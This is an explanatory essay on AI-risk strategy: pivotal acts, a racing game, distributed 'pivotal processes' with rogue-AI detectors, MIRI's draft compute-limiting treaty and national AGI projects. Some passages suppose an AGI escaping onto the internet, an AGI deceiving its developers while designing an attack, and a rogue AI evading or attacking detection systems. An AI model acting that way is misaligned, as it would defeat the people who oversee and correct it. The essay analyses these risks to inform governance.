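Something would also have to make the team keep its promise. People can rely on contracts and laws because courts can call on more force than either side has, but after a successful pivotal act, nobody might have more force than the team. The Roman Republic normally limited a dictator's term to six months, and for centuries dictators stepped down, partly because the Senate, the other magistrates and the citizen army were still there when the emergency ended. Sulla and Caesar broke the pattern after winning civil wars, when few people could hold them to the limit. People also could not wait for the team's members to die, as they have often done with rulers in the past, because the team could leave enforcement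 to AI systems that would not age and whose preferences it had chosen.

The team might try to build the limit into the machine, but then it would have to decide who could switch the machine off. If outsiders could, the developers whom the machine was restraining would try to switch it off immediately. If only the team could, everyone would depend on the team's goodwill. If nobody could, a mistake in the machine's instructions might be permanent, and people might never be able to build the aligned AI they had wanted the extra time for. The team could instead set an automatic expiry date, but alignment might still be unsolved by then, and a team allowed to extend the deadline could keep extending it.

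The team could instead share the off switch among several governments before it acted, which would give outsiders a real check on its power. But if those governments could agree to share the switch, they might also be able to agree to restrict AI, and then the team would have much less reason to act alone.

### Pressure from inside the project

Soares's defence assumes that the group will have plenty of time once its rivals are gone. *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* describes how this assumption could be wrong even if the act went perfectly.

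In its main scenario, a group of people keep enhancing their intelligence, giving each new version of the treatment to only a quarter of the group as a precaution. They then build a limited AI that uploads them, permanently removes the threat from other projects and keeps everyone in the group sane. By majority vote, they can launch a much more powerful AI to shape the future. They can also take away the vote of any member the treatment has damaged. A popular proposal for the final AI's goals already exists, and they plan to spend a long time checking it.

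Then the people who received the latest treatment notice that it has changed their values. If the others find out, they may remove those people's votes. If the group keeps enhancing itself, the next generation may have different values again. The altered members can therefore influence the final AI only if it launches soon. They are the smartest people in the group, so they may be able to persuade the rest to hurry. They could truthfully argue that waiting is dangerous because a later generation might have strange values and hide them.

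Haste would be dangerous because the proposal might have a flaw that nobody has found. The people who made the limited AI would be good at giving an AI the goals they had chosen, but not necessarily at noticing that the goals were bad. The essay compares this to the difference between putting a man on the Moon and predicting how the Moon programme will affect society.

It also gives a real example of an overlooked flaw. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. One published version would have given extra influence to people who valued hurting others for its own sake, and this went unnoticed for years.

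The scenario depends on a long chain of events, and its author admits that every added detail makes it less likely. It is best read as a counterexample to the idea that removing all rivals guarantees enough time. It does not show how often such a rush would happen.

A simpler version in the same essay needs no enhancement or uploading. A large population of ordinary people controls the limited AI, and launching the final one requires two thirds of the votes in a referendum. Suppose 70 percent support one plan for the future, but their share falls by one percentage point a year, so they will lose their two-thirds majority in the fourth year. They may decide to launch an AI they know they have not checked properly, because waiting would mean losing the chance to choose it.

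This version is more troubling because nobody has to be secretive or unusually ambitious. The voters only have to behave as parties often do when they expect to lose the next election. Consent and accountability do not remove the pressure, since here the public itself is in charge. The limited AI could enforce a minimum waiting period, but that would help only if the majority could not vote to shorten it. Somebody would also have to choose its length before knowing how long the checking would take.

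## Does planning a pivotal act do harm before anyone carries it out?

Critch argued in *Pivotal act intentions* that a group does damage simply by intending to shut down everyone else's AGI projects by force, whether or not it ever gets the chance. The trouble could start years before the act, while the group is still hiring.

He used "by force" broadly, to cover anything that violates or threatens other people's property or the norms of public communication. A team might use its AGI to break into competitors' computers and destroy their data, or to release tiny robots that wreck their chips without directly hurting anyone. It might flood the media with machine-written campaigns until the law required a competitor to close. Or it might demonstrate one of these powers and tell its competitors to shut down "or else". Uploading volunteers would not count as force, so his objection does not apply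 to every pivotal act.

### Us against the world

A project planning a pivotal act needs staff who will treat the rest of the world as an opponent, or at least tolerate colleagues who do. Critch expected these staff to distrust neighbouring institutions, which would then stop wanting to work with them. One critic of pivotal acts showed a small sign of this on LessWrong. He wrote that if he had an insight useful for both alignment and building AGI, he would hesitate to share it even in private, in case MIRI used it to attempt a pivotal act.

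Critch thought the distrust would also spread within the team. As a project grows, its members no longer all know each other, and people move to and from other laboratories, so it becomes less clear who counts as "us". A new employee who questions the plan may sound like an outsider, and colleagues may start to wonder whether she would betray it.

If the team obtained a powerful technology, its members would feel pressure to "finally make a difference" before competitors could stop them or prepare a defence. MIRI's 2017 criteria called for leaders willing to abandon the project if it became too dangerous. Abandoning it would be hard for people who had spent years preparing for one decisive act.

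Rivals would probably hear of the plan from people who changed jobs. They would then have more reason to race, both to keep some control over the future and to ensure that their own theory of alignment was used. They might also fear for their lives, since a raid meant only to destroy hardware could go wrong. Critch expected both reactions to make laboratories more desperate and more willing to take risks.

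These are all predictions. Critch had heard dozens of people argue for forcible shutdown, and at least a dozen stood by the argument when he pressed them. Others were joking or didn't make clear whether they meant it. At gatherings of effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities where many people worry about AI, someone would say that a certain laboratory should melt all the chip factories as soon as it had AGI, then deny meaning it. Critch wanted fewer such jokes because they could frighten anyone who took them seriously.

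These conversations show that the idea had sincere supporters, but not what happens to a laboratory that adopts it. Critch offered no data on any laboratory, and said that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not seem to hold this philosophy. If he was right about them, they were competing for other reasons. One reader objected that the incentives to race were already "over-determined", so a plan for a pivotal act would add little. Critch's prediction about racing is difficult to test because a laboratory might race just as hard without such a plan.

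### A race with one winner

The forum note *Claim* uses a small game to show how a credible plan for a pivotal act might make racing worse. Two equally capable developers each choose once whether to race towards AGI or hold back. If neither races, both score 0. A catastrophe, which has probability *p*, gives both −1. A safe AGI is worth *a* to the developer that builds it and a smaller but positive amount, *b*, to its rival.

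In the pivotal-act version, the first developer to build a safe AGI immediately controls all later AI development. The world therefore takes the risk only once, however many developers race. The expected scores are:

- Both race: (1 − p)(*a* + *b*)/2 − p each, because each is equally likely to win.
- One races: (1 − p)*a* − p for the racer and (1 − p)*b* − p for the developer that holds back.

In the other version, the winner cannot stop the loser. If both developers race, both build an AGI, and the world has to survive both attempts. The chance of that is (1 − p)², so each developer's expected score becomes (1 − p)²(*a* + *b*)/2 − [1 − (1 − p)²]. The other scores stay the same.

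Suppose p is 0.6, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5. These figures are only an illustration.

| Choices | Winner controls later AI | Winner cannot stop the loser |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 0 each | 0 each |
| One races | −0.2 for the racer, −0.4 for the other | −0.2 for the racer, −0.4 for the other |
| Both race | −0.3 each | −0.72 each |

If the winner takes control, a developer whose rival is racing does better by racing too, scoring −0.3 instead of −0.4. Both would prefer that nobody raced, but once both are racing, neither gains by stopping alone. If the winner cannot take control, joining a rival's race lowers a developer's score from −0.4 to −0.72. Holding back is then better whatever the rival does, so two sensible developers would both hold back.

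A pivotal act makes racing more attractive here because it makes racing less dangerous. With two separate attempts, the world has a 16 percent chance of surviving a race, which deters both developers. If the winner can cancel the second attempt, the chance rises to 40 percent, which is high enough to tempt them to race. Insurance can have a similar effect by leading people to take less care.

Even so, mutual restraint is still possible. The note's author wrongly claimed that it could never survive a small chance of a mistake, having left the algebra to software without checking the results carefully. With these numbers, a developer should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be racing. Rumours of a secret project could push its estimate above that threshold, and the fear that Critch described would then do harm by leading the developer to race.

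The result also depends on the danger being high. If p is 0.2, someone will race in either version. The world's chance of survival is 80 percent with a pivotal act and at most 80 percent without one, unless both developers hold back. If p is 0.1, both developers race in either version, and the pivotal act raises the chance of survival from 81 percent to 90. With these values for winning and losing, planning a pivotal act can spoil a stable truce only if p is above one half. Yudkowsky thinks the danger is at least that great, so by his own estimate the plan could do this kind of harm.

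The game simplifies a lot. It assumes that the winner gets complete control at once, though a real team might need years or fail altogether. It also assumes that p is the same whether one developer races or two, which leaves out the haste and corner-cutting that worried Critch most. The developers choose only once and cannot talk, inspect each other's work or sign an agreement.

Some readers of Critch's post suggested ways to weaken the motive to race. One proposed that nobody should found a company to commit a pivotal act, but that a good person who happened to build an AI capable of one should use it. He thought good people would not race each other because they would be equally happy for any of them to win. In the game, this makes *a* equal to *b*, so a developer gains nothing by joining a rival's race. But developers have different theories of alignment, and each may doubt that the others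 are good or careful enough. A widely known rule that the winner should act would also alarm rivals, much as an explicit plan would.

The same reader asked whether teams would be systematically biased when judging whether to act. Even unbiased teams might be dangerous because, as with careless developers, a single mistake is enough. The more teams that could attempt a pivotal act, the more likely it is that one will wrongly believe its AI is safe enough to try.

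Another reader imagined a contract under which developers would stop work if the first successful one asked them to, and the winner would treat them well in return. This raises the value of losing. If *b* were 0.9 instead of 0.5 in the dangerous version of the game, a developer should hold back unless it thought its rival was more than 91 percent likely to be racing. The others would have to trust the winner to keep its promise, but they would at least have agreed to stop, and force would be needed only against developers that had not signed or that broke the contract.

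### "The world allows"

The harms that Critch listed might still be worth accepting if nothing else could prevent extinction. He wrote the case for forcible shutdown as follows:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it extremely carefully with human values.
2. If the first group to build AGI makes it safe but allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everybody.
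3. Therefore the first group, once it believes it can safely give its AGI instructions, should use it to build weapons that find and destroy other developers' hardware.

Critch accepted the first two steps, but wanted to change "the group allows" to "the world allows" in the second. This change allows for his objection, because if the world is letting the other projects continue, it can also stop them. A company will probably develop other surprising abilities before it reaches AGI. It could show these to neutral, influential outsiders who had doubted that they were possible or worrying, and those outsiders could help bring in regulation. He still expected technology companies to advise and help governments, but didn't think one company had to do all the work or make all the decisions.

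Critch called the jump to the third step a fallacy. In a comment on *Pivotal act intentions*, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed, saying that people who made the jump had considered asking institutions for help and expected the institutions to fail. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," the reader wrote, and telling people that stopping AGI was a job for the United Nations was no use if they had no way to make the United Nations care. The reader agreed with Critch that openly advocating aggressive unilateral action was harmful.

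Another reader pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous to study it. As of 2022 the world had not banned this research, though people had shown that it could produce frightening results and had proposed many ways to regulate it. It should be easier to ban than AGI, because everyone knows what a plague is and the work brings in little money. The reader asked what model of government would lead anyone to expect a demonstration to succeed with AI after failing with viruses.

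Someone else answered that a dangerous virus threatens people more than it threatens states, while a convincing demonstration that an AI could overthrow a government would threaten the people who make the rules. The difference is real, but such a demonstration could also make governments want that AI for themselves. Another reader warned that demonstrating a capability might start an arms race, and also worried about a laboratory using its AI to persuade governments to act. With enough persuasion, the laboratory might in effect control the governments, which would not obviously be better than acting without them.

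About a year later, the reader who had cited gain-of-function research in his objection partly retracted it. There was still no ban on AI research, and he did not expect one, but governments had moved slightly closer to stopping it than he had predicted.

Critch also wrote a follow-up, *Intergenerational trauma impeding cooperative existential safety efforts*, to explain why so many people had given up on institutions. He drew on conversations with about a hundred people who had worried about AI before doing so was respectable. Many had tried to warn mainstream institutions and been ignored or mocked, and at least thirty had largely stopped trusting those institutions. He thought they were treating institutions' reaction to past AI as a permanent fact about humanity, even though more capable AI would make the danger easier to demonstrate.

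Critics of the follow-up thought this pessimism came from experience, since young people often expect to change large institutions and then learn how hard it is. One critic cited the COVID-19 pandemic as further evidence that institutions fail, but another participant had found it easier than expected to get governments to listen and do slightly more sensible things. Someone else complained that the field had hardly tried public campaigning. If so, its failure to persuade people before 2022 is weak evidence of what a serious attempt could do.

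Even if institutions are unreliable, planning a pivotal act could still be harmful. The reader who had raised gain-of-function research accepted this, but said the two strategies had to be compared. He thought aiming for a unilateral act made a successful pivotal act many times more likely than aiming for a joint act by governments, even after allowing for other people's reactions. He did not show how he had estimated this. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, came close to the opposite view in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thought strict controls on AI through ordinary politics would be an unusual achievement, but he gave them much better odds than Yudkowsky gave human survival. He also thought governments would correctly see a laboratory with overwhelming power as a threat to their existence, and would respond more strongly than Yudkowsky expected.

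Another defender of pivotal acts worried that Critch's campaign might itself do harm. If there is even a 10 percent chance that humanity will need a pivotal act, the defender argued, making the subject shameful leaves people less prepared. But Critch objected mainly to founding a company to carry out such an act, and people can study pivotal acts without doing that.

### Who should hold the shutdown tools?

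Critch thought humanity should develop ways to shut down a dangerous AI in an emergency, such as when an AGI has escaped onto the internet or a reckless country is building one. One possibility was a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse device, which can disable electronics with a burst of energy. He preferred such tools to explosives or mass brainwashing because they would do less damage to everything else. He called the idea that humanity should develop these tools Idea A, for "Alright", and distinguished it from Idea B, for "Bad", which was that AGI developers should plan to build them themselves.

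A developer that held such a tool could gain a lot by using it on a competitor, even one that posed little danger. It would also be judging the safety of its rivals' systems while competing with them. An outside body would not have that conflict of interest, so a laboratory might tolerate inspectors from that body more readily than a rival's drones. If the developer used its own AGI to design or carry out the attack, the AGI might deceive it, and an attempt to prevent one disaster could cause another. An outside body could avoid that danger by having people build the tool without AGI.

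Critch did not say which institution should hold the tool, or how it would act against a country that refused to cooperate. He originally wrote of "legitimate" global regulation, but a reader objected that the word could confuse whether something works with whether officials approve of it. Critch agreed and changed the wording to "a broader base of consensual actors". The new wording makes consent the test but doesn't settle whose consent is enough. The distinction between developer and outsider also disappears if a government with its own AGI project holds the tool.

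Yudkowsky thought Idea A was "obviously impossible in real life". He told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, and otherwise regarded the proposal as "a fairytale about what you wouldn't need to do in a brighter world". Critch replied that he might bet the same way if he were watching from outside the universe, but he didn't think it productive to stop trying to win institutions over. He later used the term "pivotal process" for a change made by many people and institutions.

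One commenter proposed a compromise in which a laboratory would build a safe AGI and try to persuade governments to carry out the shutdown, keeping a unilateral attack as a backup. The commenter saw that this could easily turn back into Idea B, since the laboratory would decide when persuasion had failed. Rivals who knew about the backup would also have nearly as much reason to fear the laboratory as if the attack were its main plan.

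### Protection without a shutdown

Critch and the people he criticized agreed that other AGI projects must eventually stop if nobody can make them safe. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned this, suggesting that if the leading AGI were safe, it might protect people while other projects kept running. It could design vaccines against engineered diseases, shut down any AI that actually attacked people, or help rival groups reach agreements. Its developer might also increase its lead peacefully by succeeding in research and business.

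Christiano also thought that aligned systems could reduce the danger gradually, without a single decisive act, by advancing alignment research, convincingly demonstrating what unaligned AI could do, and using up the opportunities an unaligned AI would need to grow explosively.

The reader admitted two weaknesses in this defence. Attackers often have the advantage because only one serious attack has to succeed. Safety work also takes time, so a careful developer might lose its lead to reckless ones. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, adds that people may not trust a good AGI enough to let it defend them, and that the AGI may lack the resources to do so. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. The remaining options he considers are all drastic, including forcibly preventing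 anyone from building AGI, relying on friendly AGIs that humans cannot correct, and building defences on a massive scale.

Nobody yet knows how much force protection would require, because that depends on whether attack or defence turns out to have the advantage. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests replacing the term "pivotal act" with "AI defense system", which leaves open what form the defence should take. A system that shut down only AIs that attacked people would still need the power to shut down almost any AI, so its owners would hold much the same power as a team planning a pivotal act. But developers whose AIs harmed nobody could expect to be left alone, so they would have less reason to race to be first.

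## Could many institutions achieve the same result together?

Critch accepted that humanity might need a change as large as the one a pivotal act would bring. But in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (June 2022), he objected to getting the whole change from one company, person or AI system. He called the change itself a pivotal outcome. A single institution could impose it on everyone else through a pivotal act, or several states and companies could each bring about part of it through what he called a pivotal process.

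His example was an "AI immune system" in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, would become far more secure. A network of emitters could also use non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI.

If a laboratory built this system alone and planted emitters in other countries without asking, that would be a pivotal act, and it would cause all the fear that Critch described in his first post. An identical system could instead result from a pivotal process, in which one company designs the emitters, another makes them, each government decides whether to install them on its own territory, and software firms secure their own products. Critch admitted that the system needed many more details, but he asked readers to assume it would work because he wanted to discuss only how it might come about.

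He thought a process would be safer because it can happen piece by piece instead of changing the whole world at once. For example, if the first country to install emitters found that they mistook a hospital's computers for a rogue AI, other countries could wait for a better version. He also thought a process would be easier, since nobody would have to keep raising the alarm about a group that planned to transform the world by itself. It also wouldn't require the kind of staff he had warned about in his first post. He imagined a chief executive wondering whether such an employee might leave with a thumb drive and turn an AGI against the company.

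Critch agreed with Yudkowsky that any act strong enough to stop every other AGI project would be dangerous. Yudkowsky concluded that somebody would have to do something dangerous, but Critch concluded that nobody should try to do it alone. Critch claimed only that a process involving many institutions would be safer and more practical than one group acting alone. Such a process would have to solve a great many coordination problems, and he did not predict that it would succeed.

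### Who would run the emitters?

Yudkowsky's reply to Critch asked other questions besides the one about a global dictatorship. He asked whether superhuman AGIs would have to rewrite the world's software so that nobody could break into it, even by exploiting faults in the chips. He also asked what violence the dictatorship would use against countries that refused, whether AI drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan, and who would control the drones. He added that nobody could compare the proposal with burning GPUs until Critch was more specific.

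Some readers tried to fill in the details. One, who had spent a career on hardware and software systems, thought Yudkowsky exaggerated the danger of hacking and sketched a design in which a group of computers inspects network traffic. These computers can send only short alerts, in a fixed format, to a supervising machine with no connection to the wider internet. A person reviews each alert before anything fires. An attacker who took over one of the inspecting computers could raise a false alarm or hide a real one, but would find it hard to get any further.

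The same reader was much less confident that anyone could say what the system should look for. A rogue AI might look like a human hacker, an intelligence agency or a researcher testing a company's security. The reader also suspected that the emitters would be warheads on missiles in practice. If the system were in the United States and the suspected AI were in Russia or China, a false alarm could mean firing a missile at a nuclear power.

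Another reader thought that every way of building the detector had a serious flaw:

- If it is imprecise and quick to fire, it will shut down computers everywhere.
- If it is imprecise and slow to fire, a rogue AI can probably escape notice.
- If it is precise but nobody updates it, it must recognize kinds of AI that did not exist when people built it.
- If it is precise and people keep updating it, a rogue AI can attack the people who write the updates.

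These problems are the same whether one institution builds the detector or fifty do, so Yudkowsky was right that dividing the work leaves the hardest questions unanswered.

### What sharing control would change

Sharing the system affects who can abuse it, and the size of the effect depends on how many owners must agree before it fires. In a hypothetical case, five governments share the emitters. Each has a 20 percent chance of agreeing to fire for a bad reason, such as crippling a rival's economy, and a 90 percent chance of agreeing when a real rogue AI appears. These numbers are invented, and they assume that each government decides independently.

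| Who must agree | Chance that a bad proposal succeeds | Chance of firing at a real rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| A single owner | 20% | 90% |
| Any one of five | 67% | Over 99.9% |
| Any three of five | 6% | 99% |
| All five | 0.03% | 59% |

Giving each of the five governments its own switch makes abuse more than three times as likely as it would be with a single owner. Requiring all five to agree almost eliminates abuse, but the system fails four times in ten when people need it. Under majority rule, both abuse and failure are less likely than with a single owner. The improvement shrinks if the governments tend to make the same mistakes, as they might if they all relied on the same detection software or if three of them belonged to one alliance.

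A process also needs less coercion to begin with, because a country that installs its own emitters has agreed to have them. But a country that refuses gets no vote, and it would face the same emitters whether one government or five controlled them. Critch's proposal therefore answers Yudkowsky's question about who controls the enforcers fairly well, but it doesn't answer his question about countries that will not submit.

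### An argument about what people may discuss

The defender of pivotal acts who had warned against making the subject shameful welcomed the idea of pivotal processes. But they expected that humanity would need something fairly sudden and local, even if milder than melting GPUs. They also thought the problem was already so hard that no one should rule out options early. Flaws can be hard to see in plans with many steps and participants, and committees can delay a promising plan until it fails.

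The defender also separated two meanings of "safer", using the American drug regulator's early restrictions on COVID-19 testing as an example. The restrictions made it less likely that a test would harm anyone, but in the defender's view the lack of tests did much more harm. Similarly, an AGI project that needs many institutions' approval may be less likely to cause a disaster itself, but also less able to prevent one caused by someone else. The defender was happy to slow the whole field down, but worried about slowing the most careful developers at the end, when reckless ones were close behind.

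This objection is strong against a process that starts after somebody has built AGI, but weak against one that finishes before then. Another reader also overlooked the possibility of finishing first, arguing that a laboratory's attitude to pivotal acts hardly matters because once it has an aligned AGI, it will ask the AGI what to do, and the AGI will talk it out of acting alone if that would be a mistake. Someone replied that a successful process might prevent anyone from building such an AGI until people had solved alignment. The reader conceded this, but thought a Manhattan Project for alignment was much more likely to succeed.

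At the end of the argument about stigma, a critic of pivotal acts gave planned acts only a 2 to 5 percent chance of being the solution, and the defender gave pivotal processes about the same. The defender suggested that each side publicly encourage people to study the other's approach. The critic was not sure that pivotal acts needed the help, since the plans people on LessWrong dismissed as unworkable were the gentler ones.

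Another reader thought everyone was arguing too abstractly. A world in which nobody has the hardware to build an AGI is safe from AGI, and one can imagine a pivotal act that would produce such a world. Nobody in the discussion had named an equally concrete outcome that a process could achieve, but researchers at MIRI published one three years later.

### MIRI gives up on the careful team

MIRI changed course partly because it had grown more hopeful about an agreement among governments. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), it had also become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time. MIRI now expected to put policy and communications ahead of research.

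MIRI wanted a worldwide halt, so it also opposed plans for a national AGI project. In *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter*, Harlan (2024) reported that Rob Bensinger had disagreed with Aschenbrenner and argued that the United States should lead an international alliance to halt progress towards superintelligence instead of racing to build it. By December, MIRI (2024) thought an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended frontier AI research.

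Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction, even if it were built by the small, careful team on which the earlier plans had depended. If no team can align such a system, none can safely use one to stop the others, so the only option left is to prevent everyone from building one.

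In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for doing that. They work on MIRI's technical governance team, but their argument doesn't depend on the book's certainty. They think that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt, and that governments worried only about war or mass unemployment might want one too. The treaty defines a superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

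The halt would have to cover the whole world. If only the United States stopped, Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably catch up with them within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, because nobody knows how long alignment will take.

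### Limiting computation

Ideally, a treaty would ban AI systems with dangerous abilities. But nobody can reliably predict what a system will be able to do before training it, so Scher and colleagues limit the amount of computation that goes into the training. They measure this in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs:

- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train an AI without asking.
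- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers must disclose their code and data and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the training in writing.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal, though a technical body may make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

The upper limit is deliberately low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much computation as the limit would allow. People could keep using existing models, but could not use more than 10²³ operations to train them further.

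Inspectors would not have to watch every computer, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips. Anyone whose chips had more combined computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, would have to keep them in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them for permitted work. Countries would have 120 days to find and register all such groups of chips. They would also track new chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible because a few companies dominate the supply chain.

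The limit on chips helps enforce the limits on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their top speed, would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with an unmonitored cluster of the largest permitted size could therefore train a small model quickly, but would need years to reach the banned range.

This works only if training methods stop improving. One estimate is that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years. Anyone with 16 of these chips could then train it in a week without telling anybody.

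The treaty would therefore also restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many unmonitored sites, and improvements in AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. Officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. They admit a few people developing an entirely different kind of AI on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

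### What would happen to a country that refused?

The treaty's answer to this question is much more direct than Critch's. Countries outside it could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If one of them seemed to be building a superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, freeze its assets, ban its citizens from travelling and appeal to the UN Security Council. If these measures failed, or there was no time to try them, members could sabotage the country's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, which the draft calls Protective Actions.

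The attackers would not have to prove that the country intended to build a superintelligence, because under the draft, anyone who trains an AI above the limits without permission is presumed to have that aim. A member could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but during that year it would have to surrender or disable its large groups of chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it could still be attacked if it tried again.

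Scher and colleagues also limit the use of force. An attack must be necessary and proportionate, and the attackers may not annex territory or use the attack as a pretext for overthrowing a government. They must publicly explain what they are attacking and what would make them stop. Other members promise not to retaliate. But the country under attack may not have made that promise, and if it has nuclear weapons, the attackers cannot count on its restraint.

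The authors cite Stuxnet and the 2025 air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites as precedents, but they add that precedents show only that governments are willing to take such actions, not that the actions work. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions. The world has so far survived that failure, but MIRI believes it would not survive a single failure of a treaty on superintelligence.

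### Two governments and a veto

The treaty would create a kind of global authority. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would oversee the technical body that sets the detailed rules. Either country could veto the Council's decisions. The Council could add members and amend the treaty. Other countries could make recommendations, but the Council could ignore them.

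Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse a system that gathers chips into known places, monitors training and tracks researchers, but they argue mainly that the present course is more dangerous. They think a private company will probably build the first superintelligence, perhaps with help from government agencies, and that if the system is aligned, between one and ten people might control it. A halt would prevent this and give the world time to create institutions that could handle such power. They add that governments already carry out extensive surveillance, inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research, and that shared control, narrow powers and transparency would reduce the risk of abuse.

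The main answer is persuasive to anyone who thinks that superintelligence is coming soon and would give its owners enormous power. Those who doubt this will compare the treaty with ordinary life instead and find its powers excessive. Similar powers already exist, which shows that governments can run such a system but gives little assurance that they would run it well.

Shared control is a safeguard only if the voting rules make it one, and the draft's rules are weak. The Council must agree unanimously before inspectors can make a surprise visit to a suspicious site, and nothing in the draft stops the United States or China from vetoing an inspection on its own territory. Yet any member may launch an attack on credible evidence without a vote, and the Council reviews the attack only afterwards. Because the Council needs consensus to act, either government could also block a penalty for its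 own attack.

Scher and colleagues reply that no treaty can stop a country from doing what it thinks necessary to defend itself, and that stating the consequences openly makes the threat more effective. Both points are reasonable, but a country that attacks with legal permission and a promise that other members will not punish it risks less than one that attacks without them. Requiring a Council vote first would make abuse harder, but it would also let the United States or China protect a secret project of its own.

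The draft suggests lifting the halt after alignment researchers have built up a record of success over many years and the world has set up a closely monitored project to develop AI further. Either of the two governments could also veto lifting it, even if most other countries believed the danger had passed.

To those other countries, the arrangement might feel more like an act by two institutions than like Critch's process. It would still be much less dangerous than an act by a small team with an AGI, which would have a new and possibly unbeatable weapon. The Council would rely on inspectors, trade restrictions and armed forces that its members already have. The two governments could do great harm if they abused their position, but other countries could still resist them, and the treaty would not have given either government a decisive strategic advantage.

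Scher and colleagues did not think that the United States or China was worried enough in 2025 to sign the treaty. They suggested starting with smaller steps, such as secure lines of communication between officials and advance notice of large training runs, and adding binding limits later. But the treaty becomes harder to enforce the longer it is delayed. It mainly controls the training of new models, which is enough only if the existing ones are fairly harmless. If a model could do much of the work of AI research, inspectors would also have to monitor what people used it for, which would be far more intrusive and might not be possible. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 had not clearly reached that point, but expected monitoring to become harder as AI improved.

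## Why have one national AGI project, and would it deliver what it promises?

One government can start a national AGI project on its own, but the halt that Scher and colleagues drafted cannot begin until the United States and China both agree to it. Supporters of a national project tend to think it is naive to hope for an agreement with China. They want the United States to build AGI first and use its lead to manage the danger.

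### A forecast and a recommendation

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a national AGI project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He predicted that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. Alarming demonstrations of AI, and perhaps the discovery of Chinese spies in American laboratories, would persuade Washington that it needed one. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and electricity. He thought outright nationalization was possible but expected something looser, such as a joint venture in which the laboratories dealt with the Defense Department much as Boeing does.

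Aschenbrenner called his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", but he also endorsed a national project. He distrusted government and doubted that it would run the project well, but he thought every alternative was worse. In his view, private companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and no chief executive should personally command the world's most powerful weapon. He also expected competing companies to neglect safety during an intelligence explosion, when events would move too fast for ordinary regulation. The dates in his forecast have not yet passed, although Trump said in September 2026 that he would not nationalize the companies.

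In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, quoted and attacked the recommendation that same month in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, writing that an AGI race "is a suicide race" (Tegmark, 2024).

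Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, examined how a national project might work and how it could fail. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including laboratory staff, intelligence professionals and special forces operators. They think the United States must secure its AI development whether or not it sets up a national project. They want any such project to develop AI-powered "denial capabilities", whose details they redacted, and to help disrupt similar projects abroad. Aschenbrenner likewise wanted tools for shutting down rogue superintelligences that other developers had built carelessly. Both plans therefore include something close to a pivotal act, carried out by a government instead of a small team.

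Supporters promise that one project would reduce racing between American companies, increase the American lead over China and protect model weights from theft.

### A lead is useful only if someone spends it

Merging the companies would remove the rivalry between them, though teams inside the project might still compete. How much this would help depends on the alternative. A government could instead regulate several companies to slow them down. Competition also has some benefits for safety. Forethought points out that rival companies have reason to look for faults in one another's systems, and to publish safety research to seem more responsible than their competitors.

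The argument about China is less obvious, because it implies that speeding up can lead to more caution. A project that pooled all the American chips might reach AGI sooner. With a larger lead, it could stop at the most dangerous point, when its systems were about as capable as people but not yet far beyond them. The table shows how this could work and how it could go wrong, using invented figures that count months from the day of the decision.

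| Situation | US reaches AGI | China reaches AGI | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several American companies | 24 | 30 | 6 |
| One American project, and China carries on as before | 18 | 30 | 12 |
| One American project, and China merges its own | 18 | 22 | 4 |
| The same, but bureaucracy slows the American project | 22 | 22 | 0 |

In the second row, the project could pause for eleven months and still finish first. In the third, the merger shrinks the lead and brings AGI six months closer, which leaves everyone less time to prepare. Nobody knows which row is the most realistic. Forethought tentatively expects China to respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal the weights, but says this could be wrong if China lacks the chips to compete.

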